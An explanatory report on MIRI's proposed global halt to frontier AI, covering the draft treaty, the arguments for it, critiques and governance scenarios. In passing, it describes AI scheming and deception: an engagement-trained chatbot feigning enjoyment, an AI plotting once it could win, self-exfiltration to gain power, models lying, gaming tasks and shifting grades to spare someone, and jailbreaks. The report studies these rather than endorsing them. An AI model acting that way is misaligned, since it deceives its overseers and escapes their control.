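# MIRI's proposals for a global halt to frontier AI and an international off switch

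## What MIRI is asking for and how the proposal developed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argues that governments should halt the development of more capable general-purpose artificial intelligence worldwide. Its most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop companies and governments from training AI models beyond a fixed size and from doing the research that makes such models more powerful. People could keep using existing AI systems. Large collections of AI chips would move into declared data centers, where inspectors could check that nobody was using them to build more powerful AI.

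Work at the frontier would resume only once it could proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI post that launched the draft, says this could take decades. The post also explains why the draft covers all work that advances general AI capabilities, including work that might turn out to be harmless. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and nobody knows at what point in development it would become too late to stop.

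### The terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's draft treaty uses a narrower legal test, which is whether an AI could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue its makers' intended aims, and misalignment means failing to do so. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was frontier AI in March 2023 but no longer is.

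Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large arrays of numbers. In training, computers adjust those numbers repeatedly until the network does well at its tasks. Inference means running the finished network, for example to answer a user's question. Much of the proposal depends on the distinction between training and inference, because a government can forbid large training runs and still let a hospital or a software firm use existing models.

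Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, that it uses. MIRI's draft would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 FLOP and would ban it above 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the earliest of which was GPT-4. The ban would therefore start at less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. This goes slightly further than a halt, because new training would have to drop back below a level that the industry passed years ago.

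Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors called AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Computing speed is usually measured in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the speed of a single H100. The H100 is a chip from the American company NVIDIA with roughly three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. MIRI would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns and would have cost around $500,000 in 2025. The proposal concentrates on hardware because software is very hard to police, while the chip supply chain depends on a few companies. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

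MIRI uses "halt" to mean a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, and "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to impose a halt on demand, whether or not governments ever do so.

### From building AI to aligning it

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem. From roughly 2006 to 2012, it built communities concerned with risks to human survival. From 2013 it worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act, and in 2017 it moved to alignment projects that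 involved more engineering.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI scaled back its alignment program and spent the next two years looking for other plans.

MIRI's leaders thought an enforceable worldwide agreement would be so difficult that they put more hope in a technical solution, despite little progress towards one. Yudkowsky had told people who favoured policy work to first try the easier problem of winning a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. He later denied that he had become optimistic about policy, saying there was "just nothing else left."

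### The TIME article and the pause letter of March 2023

GPT-4 came out in mid-March 2023. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, whose institute, Mila, announced his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

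Yudkowsky did not sign. He answered the same day in TIME magazine with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He thought a six-month moratorium better than none, and said he respected those who had signed, but he held that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His own demands were these:

- An indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries.
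- The closure of all large GPU clusters, the computer farms where developers produce the most powerful models.
- A ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Governments would lower it over the years, to offset algorithms that get more out of each operation.
- Tracking of every GPU sold.
- Immediate multinational agreements, so that forbidden work could not simply move to another country.
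- Willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement, and to run some risk of nuclear exchange in doing so.

He could imagine one exemption, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and never to the point where it starts talking or planning, but he would drop it if it complicated matters. He wrote that if the policy began in the United States, China would have to see that America was not seeking an advantage.

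The two documents differ most visibly in the length of the pause, because they had different purposes. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, presented the six months as a chance for racing companies to coordinate on safer ways to proceed. It accepted that the letter's wider measures, such as oversight of large pools of computing power, would take longer. Yudkowsky wanted time to develop a science that did not yet exist. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, a six-month pause would accomplish almost nothing by itself.

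The letter was also narrower in that its request concerned a handful of developers, and the Future of Life Institute stressed that it meant no ban on other AI research or on products already on the market. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly, but they did not explain how anyone would verify compliance. Yudkowsky was explicit about the force that should back an agreement, but his article said almost nothing about inspection or who would decide that a violation had occurred. Both camps nevertheless proposed limits based on computation. The institute's staff treated the computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power, and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold.

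In notes added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky explained that he meant the allies should not let a nuclear threat deter them from a conventional strike, and that he was not proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that an alliance prepared to attack outsiders would be extraordinary, but a plan that needed every country's consent seemed impossible to him. He also said he did not expect governments to adopt any of his proposal.

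### The turn to policy

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. In December 2023 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was one of sixteen people invited to a US Senate forum on AI and doomsday scenarios. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened the forum by asking the guests how probable they thought doomsday was. Bourgon's *Written statement* to the forum (2023) still described MIRI as an institute that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

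On 5 January 2024, the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made MIRI's change of course official. MIRI now had three objectives: an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of such an agreement, and research, which would probably rank below the other two. Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. First, MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was nine years away. Second, the public and policymakers had taken warnings of extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted.

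The evidence for that second reason was fairly thin. It consisted of web traffic, one senator's questions, statements by prominent scientists and company heads, and the reactions of non-specialists who had talked with MIRI's staff and friends. Bourgon himself called policy work very unlikely to succeed, but he preferred it because every other plan he knew of looked worse.

The update also introduces the off switch as a fallback. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI thought they should at least build the legal and technical capability to shut down a dangerous project, or to stop the whole field later. In a footnote, Bourgon wrote that MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people would first enhance human intelligence, for instance by simulating a human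 brain on a computer, and leave the alignment problem to the resulting smarter minds.

Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, recorded her disagreement with the new priorities in the update itself. She thought research remained the institute's comparative advantage and wanted more of it to serve regulators, for example through safety standards. She expected persuading scientific advisers and laboratory decision-makers to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

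Outside readers questioned the premise that alignment will come too late. One replied to MIRI that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about whether the problem could be solved within a decade. I find no real answer to this in the exchange that followed, though a defender of the strategy said the case for government intervention would look much weaker without the premise. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI posted the same text, another commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would only discourage technical research.

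Thiergart founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024, according to her staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*. The team later wrote the draft treaty. It started with two members, Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and Stewart announced plans for five to eight by the end of the year. Its first assignments were to look for weaknesses in responsible scaling policies, the voluntary rules under which AI companies tie safety measures to the capabilities of their models, and to answer requests for comment from public bodies. MIRI's *Technical Governance Team* page lists among the team's early work comments on a proposed US rule that would make developers report on advanced models and computing clusters.

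MIRI (2024) stated its position more starkly in its December 2024 end-of-year update, writing that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. It expected to spend $5.6 million that year, a small budget for an organisation that hoped to change the policy of the world's two largest powers.

### The documents of 2025 and 2026

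On 1 May 2025 MIRI (2025) released its governance team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and favours an off switch that leads to a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty followed in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and appears in a report of more than fifty pages. MIRI calls it an example of an agreement and invites others to improve it.

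The draft keeps much of the TIME article, including the cap on computation, the tracking of chips, and military action against outsiders as a last resort. Its largest addition is restrictions on research into algorithms, because according to MIRI, better methods and hardware would keep lowering the bar for training a potentially lethal AI. The governance team also keeps the option Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, which was to offset better training methods by lowering the cap. The team is more permissive than Yudkowsky was. It would allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and it promises continued access to current AI, which gives countries outside the coalition a reason to join. To fill the gap Yudkowsky left on inspection, it proposes an international agency to monitor chips and training runs.

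In 2026 MIRI began examining how governments could lose the ability to halt AI development. The draft treaty appeared on 15 July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that their framework would be technically sufficient to forestall ASI if governments adopted it today. They warn that further advances in AI could make it less effective and acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

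## Why MIRI says a worldwide halt is necessary

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds ASI with methods and knowledge close to today's, everyone on Earth will die. The case for MIRI's draft treaty needs only a weaker claim. In the accompanying report, MIRI argues that alignment is far from guaranteed to succeed, not that it will fail, and that this uncertainty is reason enough to stop.

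The steps are the same in both cases:

1. Developers cannot choose or reliably inspect the goals of AI systems made with current methods, and they are not on track to learn how before somebody builds ASI.
2. A misaligned ASI would probably kill everyone.
3. Nobody can predict how capable an AI must be before it becomes that dangerous.
4. An ASI threatens everyone, wherever its makers build it.
5. Governments must therefore stop frontier development early, in every country, and for as long as alignment takes.

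Most of the book's critics within AI safety agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree with MIRI about how likely that is and whether less drastic measures could prevent it.

### Goals that nobody can set or inspect

Programmers can fix a bug in ordinary software by finding the faulty lines and rewriting them. They cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from hundreds of billions, sometimes trillions, of numbers acting together. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in the numbers that goes with a particular kind of input or output. But according to MIRI, nobody can say with certainty why a system made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and nobody can edit the numbers by hand to give it a chosen goal.

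Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce goals that developers did not intend. The blogger Scott Alexander explains their main analogy in *Book Review* (2025). Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but it produced a mix of drives such as hunger, lust and the wish for status. People with those drives now use contraception and join monasteries. Training might go wrong in the same way. Their book imagines a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. Mink might prefer artificial conversation partners to real people, or strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does. While still weak, it would claim to enjoy talking with humans, because that would keep the company happy.

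In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier thinks the way developers make today's AI may weaken MIRI's case. The most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When they have harmed people, the reasons have been easy to understand. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users keeps them coming back, which makes money. Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious in 2023 for a jealous outburst at a journalist, but by September 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and such open hostility was extremely rare. Collier also points out that Yudkowsky already expected alien values in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. If he reached the same conclusion from the opposite assumption, it can't depend much on the fact that developers now grow AI rather than design it by hand. She accepts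 that fixes for a 2023 chatbot may fail on more capable and autonomous systems.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, who also reviewed the book, argued that developers can test an AI in many different environments. A commenter on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, answered that nobody can test it in the environments that matter. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives a reason for this concern in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. An AI too weak to take over the world gains nothing by plotting to, so the first AI that could succeed might also be the first to scheme in earnest. He thinks it might equally well resemble earlier models, and calls this a hard question.

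A reviewer for the newsletter Changing Lanes raised a more basic doubt in *Book Review*, arguing that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want anything. When reposting the review, the reviewer pointed to a newer experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when they learned that a negative verdict would get the transcript's author punished, but only 3% of the time when a positive verdict would bring the punishment. They changed their grading to spare someone, which looks much like wanting something. But they seem to have wanted to be lenient in a familiar human way, so the result fits Collier's picture at least as well as MIRI's.

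MIRI's main evidence that developers are not on track is that they have failed to solve easier problems. Users can still "jailbreak" leading models by wording requests so that the models do what their developers tried to prevent. Models also exploit loopholes to score well on tasks, and lie to users, despite developers' best efforts to stop them. MIRI expects much harder problems to appear only when models are so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. Yudkowsky's pessimism is older than most of this evidence. In a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he called it obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard" (cited in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

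### Whether humanity gets more than one try

An ASI could have reason to kill people without hating them, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal and humans could switch it off or build a rival. People might also die as a side effect, for example if a huge industrial expansion gave off enough waste heat to boil the oceans. Collier reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that an ASI would be able and inclined to take over the world, but more disagreement about whether everyone would then die.

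The sharpest dispute is about how humanity would reach that point. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that humanity gets one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, and that engineers rarely succeed at something so hard without learning from failures. Collier thinks this makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from below human ability to far above it, for instance by repeatedly improving its own design. The book gives that idea two sentences in its introduction. She argues that if progress is continuous, researchers can study each generation of AI and will get more than one try. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* likewise says that Yudkowsky and Soares tried to adopt a broader view but still sounded as if they were reasoning from the older picture of a sudden leap.

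Alexander found the same assumption in the book's story of how the world might end. In it, a company gives an AI named Sable a new technique that makes it much smarter whenever it runs on more chips, and Sable becomes dangerous almost at once. He considered the technique an unjustified addition that turns a story about many gradually improving AIs into one about a single AI that "wakes up". Alexander had worked with the team behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes misaligned during testing and people gradually hand it control of the economy because doing so is profitable. He says he has argued with Yudkowsky and Soares about the sudden change and still does not understand why they expect it.

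Harms replies that the case does not depend on a sudden leap. Sable cannot improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, and he says Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that slow progress can kill everyone too. He also denies that MIRI considers current alignment research irrelevant, and he considers it useful but insufficient. To explain why humanity gets only one attempt, he compares ASI to an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers can learn a lot about deflecting it from earlier spaceflight, but they still have only one chance. People would also learn something from a failed takeover by a weaker AI, but they would still have no experience with an AI strong enough to succeed.

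In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier answered that no particular level of intelligence makes a system capable of taking over the world. She expects a wide range of AIs that outperform human experts but cannot defeat humanity on their own. She thinks the outcome will depend on how people respond while such AIs exist, both alone and working with other AIs.

Harms seems right that humanity will get only one chance to handle the first AI able to take over. How likely humanity is to fail depends on how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems still holds for that first AI, and long, gradual progress would give them more to learn from. MIRI can therefore argue that ASI is dangerous without assuming a sudden leap in capabilities, but it is much harder to show that extinction is nearly certain. MacAskill expects a pace between gradual progress and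 a sudden leap. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' progress in one year, and he gives a 10–20% chance to a much larger acceleration.

### Why early, global and long

MIRI says researchers have no reliable way to tell in advance which training run would produce a dangerous AI, so governments can't count on stopping just before it and should set conservative limits now. MIRI also wants to stop before such a model exists because, once it does, somebody could cause a catastrophe merely by running it. Governments would then have to police inference as well as training, which would require far more intrusive controls. Meanwhile, AI chips keep spreading, and states may start building secret facilities as they recognize how ASI would affect their power.

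Even if AI has improved along fairly predictable curves, as Collier argues in a different context, that does little to help a government choose a safe limit, because a smooth curve of average performance doesn't show where on it an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and it has spent years there. This is awkward for him and gives some hope of a warning period, but an error of several years by a prominent forecaster also lends some support to MIRI's claim that such forecasts are unreliable.

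MIRI says the halt must be global because a partial one would only change who builds ASI. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would reach the current frontier in perhaps a couple of years. MacAskill warns that a badly run halt that stopped only the leaders would let others catch up, and if development then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more competitors would be racing than before. MIRI's proposed halt would include everyone, so this objection applies most to a halt that some developers evade or that collapses early.

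MIRI's case for a worldwide halt depends partly on its claim that ASI built anywhere would threaten the national security of every state. One objection is that other AIs or better defences might contain a rogue ASI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that thousands of AIs could bide their time and act together once they could win. MIRI adds that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker. Even where defenders would eventually have the advantage, as they might in computer security, attackers could strike before the defences are ready. An ASI might also invent weapons nobody has prepared for. MIRI calls it overwhelmingly likely that at least one such technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. This is a confident forecast about inventions that do not exist, and MIRI supports it with plausible examples rather than measurements.

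MIRI prefers an agreement that can last for decades, and that leaders can end sooner, because it is uncertain how hard alignment is. It concedes that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but says that five years might not be enough.

### The argument from a 10% chance

Someone who doubts that ASI would almost certainly kill everyone may still find a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and MIRI bases its case for the treaty on this. It says that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and that societies take stringent precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths, with nuclear power as its main example. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

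MIRI's main statistical support is a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", so the median answer was below 10%. The question was premised on AI coming to outperform humans at every task, and "extremely bad" can include disasters that people survive. The respondents specialized in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting a technology's effects on the world, and they answered when the most capable systems were much weaker than those of 2026. The survey shows that serious concern was common in the field, but it can't establish that 10% is the right figure.

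Estimates by prominent individuals vary much more widely, partly because they refer to different events:

| Who | Estimate | What the estimate refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, in 2023 | 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
| Alexander | Under 25% | "Doom", without a precise definition |
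| MacAskill | 1–40%; elsewhere 1–10% | AI taking over |
| MIRI, as Alexander reads its position | About 95–99% | AI wiping out humanity |

A 10% risk would justify a halt only if the halt would lower the risk a great deal, less drastic measures would not, and the halt did not bring comparable dangers of its own. MacAskill says it would be consistent to believe that the risk is 10% and that only a moratorium would reduce it, but that he knows nobody who believes both. This isn't surprising, because people who put the risk at 10% usually expect ordinary safety work to succeed in most cases, so they have reason to think that more of it would lower the risk further. MacAskill wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, with many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI down at the critical time. He worries that MIRI's message leads people to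 neglect these easier gains, or to conclude that the cause is hopeless because a decades-long ban will never happen.

Bensinger argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions that would make the race safe, so racing carries at least a double-digit chance of ruin. In a later conversation, which he posted under *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he said MIRI cares much more about agreement that governments should monitor computing power and might need to halt AI than about whether the risk is 20–50% or higher. MacAskill supports monitoring and says the option to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable. A commenter reversed the burden of proof by asking how anyone could be confident enough in current alignment work to call a moratorium unnecessary. I think much of the disagreement is about who bears that burden, which a survey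 of probabilities cannot settle.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, regretted that the book had emphasized the stronger claim. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he called the book's first two parts the best explanation of misalignment risk for a general audience, but said the book ignored crucial counterarguments and did not persuade him of its thesis. He told Bensinger that the weaker claims were the ones that mattered for decisions.

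Alexander has a different worry about acting on small probabilities. People who warn of falling sperm counts, collapsing birth rates or dying insects can also say that a 5–10% chance of disaster justifies changing everything. Societies mostly wait for better evidence, and this has often served them well. When governments did act on fears of overpopulation, they sterilised millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. But waiting also left the United States unprepared for COVID-19. Alexander has no general rule for telling these cases apart. He concludes that AI deserves more concern than most of these dangers, and that it is especially important to act before a superintelligence exists, because afterwards it could outwit any response.

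### Having AI do the alignment research

A short pause might be enough if AI could do most of the alignment research. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, since disbanded, to pursue this idea, which is also a main focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Researchers would start with an AI they had good reason to trust, or could at least control, and have it work out how to align a somewhat more capable successor. The successor would then help align the next system, and so on.

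MIRI accepts that such a plan might work if companies became much more cautious, but calls it "an irresponsible gamble". It argues that early human-level AIs may not be good enough to solve alignment quickly, and that AIs that are good enough would be more dangerous to create. The plan also requires the early AIs either to be aligned already or to do useful work under human control despite being misaligned. MIRI considers both unlikely and doubts that anyone could establish either with confidence.

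Some evidence on the first objection came in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program had AI agents devise training methods and data to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. Their best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvements also held on a benchmark the team had held back, in audits of longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on.

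The team also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to develop a method for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods did better. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not help. The researchers had very little time and only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents would beat a human team that could spend months on the problem. But the result is difficult to reconcile with a general claim that AI is too weak to contribute. The methods also carried over from a smaller model to one 4.7 times larger. This is roughly what people who expect to learn alignment gradually are counting on, although the larger model is still far from an ASI.

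The experiment has less bearing on MIRI's second objection. Public benchmarks could already measure every failure in it, so people can check the results themselves. They would have to take a researcher's word that an untested kind of AI will not turn on its makers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published three months earlier, focuses on this harder-to-check work. It sets aside both sabotage by a scheming AI and the chance that nobody finds a solution. It argues that much of alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so AIs doing the research could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor the humans notice. The experiment's success on ten measurable failures does not rule out such mistakes, which would lead developers to build the next system in the false belief that it was safe, even if every AI involved had done its honest best.

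Automated alignment research, like that done by AI agents in the August experiment, could probably continue during a halt, within whatever limits the treaty's monitoring agency set. MIRI's draft would let existing AI systems keep running, and MIRI notes that the agency could authorise special training runs for narrow safety purposes. But the draft would stop developers from using the research straight away to build a more capable successor, a step the companies' plan depends on.

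## Four paths for governments and the case for an off switch

A government that fears a catastrophe from AI has to consider how rival states and its own companies will react to what it does. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four ways events could go. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote the agenda, which gives the team's views rather than those of the whole institute.

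The team rated each scenario on four dangers. Loss of control means AI takes power from humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Misuse means people use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as by making a biological weapon. War means an AI-related war between great powers. Bad lock-in means the world gets stuck in a harmful state, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
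|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States jointly build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build ASI and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies develop AI with little interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold each other back by threatening to wreck AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

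The team derived these ratings mainly from its general descriptions of the scenarios and attached no probabilities to them. The method favours the halt because the halt's low ratings describe one that governments have already agreed on and can enforce, while the national project's ratings include everything that could go wrong along the way. The team lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but the table has no rating for an attempt that fails halfway. The halt's low rating for war is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's later draft treaty, which allows military attack as a last resort.

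When MIRI announced the agenda, one reader objected that it lumps together disasters of very different sizes. Humanity could recover from most wars and terrorist attacks but not from extinction, and a government may have to accept more of one risk to reduce another. A defender of the agenda agreed, and suggested giving the most weight to loss of control, then to bad lock-in, and less to misuse and war. With those weights, the halt still ranks first, but mutual sabotage becomes the clear second choice despite its high risk of war.

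### Building the switch before deciding to use it

MIRI's team describes an off switch that would let a legitimate authority find and shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world and keep them shut, for decades if necessary. The authority could be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could also let governments stop one kind of work, or stop work for a limited time, without halting the whole field.

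The team sees too little political will for a halt, so it separates building the switch from using it and mainly asks humanity to "preserve the option to halt". Some of the infrastructure would take years to build, so governments that waited until they wanted to stop might be unable to. States could also start building without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

People who expect alignment to be easy may still fear that terrorists will use a model to help design a pathogen, or that a rival's AI will upset the military balance. Governments would need much the same tools against these dangers, because they would have to know where the chips are and what people use them for, and be able to stop dangerous uses. The team calls it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt AI if it decides to, and even MacAskill, who opposes MIRI's halt, values the option to slow down.

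Building an off switch is more controversial than the principle behind it. States would have to accept monitoring of their data centers even if no one ever ordered a halt. The switch would also make a halt much easier to impose, which gives opponents of a halt a reason to resist building it. A country that expects to win the race to ASI would gain little from a mechanism that lets its rivals stop it. The team acknowledges that somebody could abuse the switch to gain authoritarian power. It hopes to limit this risk through a treaty that imposes the same duties on every member and is agreed before any country gains an overwhelming lead.

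If governments did use the switch, the team imagines up to three stages:

1. Governments deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. They can skip this stage if they act before an emergency happens.
2. A pause of months to years gives them time to set up lasting controls. If the United States had a large lead, it could stop alone at first, which would show other countries that it took the danger seriously, and negotiate while they caught up. With a small lead, it would need China to stop at the same time.
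3. A moratorium lasts for years, decades or even centuries, until development can safely resume. Narrow AI for medicine and biology continues, and a single international project might cautiously develop more advanced systems.

The team cites two precedents, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It concedes that neither is a close match. Banned technologies have often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful to economies and armies before its development has to stop. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work that uses the same equipment.

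Another reader doubted that a long pause could last, since a single actor could break it and others would struggle to check compliance. One of the agenda's defenders replied that governments can change those conditions. For example, in a world without advanced AI chips, a secret project would take a long time and be easy to detect. Eliminating these chips would address the technical doubt but make the political problem harder, because governments would have to give up far more than the right to train new models.

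### A US race to superintelligence

In the US National Project, the government first helps AI companies protect their secrets and restricts exports to rivals. It then takes control of development, perhaps by nationalising companies, forming a partnership with them or starting its own project. Other developers join or shut down. The project uses AI systems to do AI research, so that each generation helps build a better one. If this produces an ASI that does what its makers intend, the government uses it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, stops rival AI projects and may force other states to accept an American-led order.

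MIRI's team took this story from the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei. It calls the strategy reckless but thinks the US government is likely to try something like it. The team compares the strategy to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, which each cost about half a percent of US GDP in their peak years.

The team lists seven ways the project could fail:

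- China overtakes the United States.
- Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous AI.
- Other powers go to war, threaten to, or sabotage the project.
- The project runs out of chips, or automated research stops producing large gains.
- The ASI is misaligned, because alignment is too hard or because the project rushed it.
- The ASI works but cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, so it gives no decisive advantage.
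- Someone uses the AI to seize power, or the steps that would make the world safe prove politically impossible.

If the project ran out of chips, it would fail, but this wouldn't necessarily harm anyone and might leave the world safer. Most of the other failures could be catastrophic. The team rates misuse as a low risk here because central control would make it easier to keep AI from terrorists.

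The argument depends most on misalignment. The team assumes that an ASI built in a race would probably be misaligned and kill everyone, so a US win would be about as bad as a Chinese one. It acknowledges that readers may disagree on this point, among others. Anyone who expects alignment to work has reason to care a great deal about who builds ASI first, and the list of failures includes no probabilities that might change their mind.

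The team also hopes that those running a national project would notice the danger and shift to a halt. If development were in one place, fewer organisations would have to stop, and the measures that protect an American lead, such as export controls and tighter security, would also help to enforce a halt. The agenda therefore includes the question of how to concentrate more AI development in the United States. One reader warned that this could make war more likely, because most states probably fear a rival with advanced AI more than they fear misaligned AI, and they might mistake American preparations for a halt for an effort to win.

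### Leaving development to the companies

In the Light-Touch scenario, company executives and boards decide what to build. The government may help them guard their models, limit the most dangerous forms of competition and buy AI for military use, much as it buys from defence contractors. The economy benefits quickly, and China sees no Manhattan Project that it needs to match or sabotage. Having several developers might also keep power more widely spread, but MIRI's team doubts this. It expects great economic inequality in any case, and doesn't think competition between companies would prevent one of them from seizing power.

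The team's main prediction is that this arrangement cannot last. Companies can't protect their models from foreign intelligence services without help, and openly released models would eventually assist terrorists. Once AI can help design new weapons, governments will want more control over it.

The team considered three ways the scenario might still end well. First, a company's AI could give the United States a decisive advantage, with much the same dangers as the national project. Second, developers could build defences so good that nobody could do much harm with AI. The team thinks this idea, called defensive acceleration, would fail against biological weapons, which favour the attacker. Threats of retaliation would not deter attackers who are willing to die. Third, the United States and China could agree to monitor each other's projects while slowly making their AI more capable. All three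 endings require alignment to be fairly easy. The third would also require inspectors to tell safe progress from the development of a misaligned system, which no current method can do reliably.

### Deterrence by sabotage

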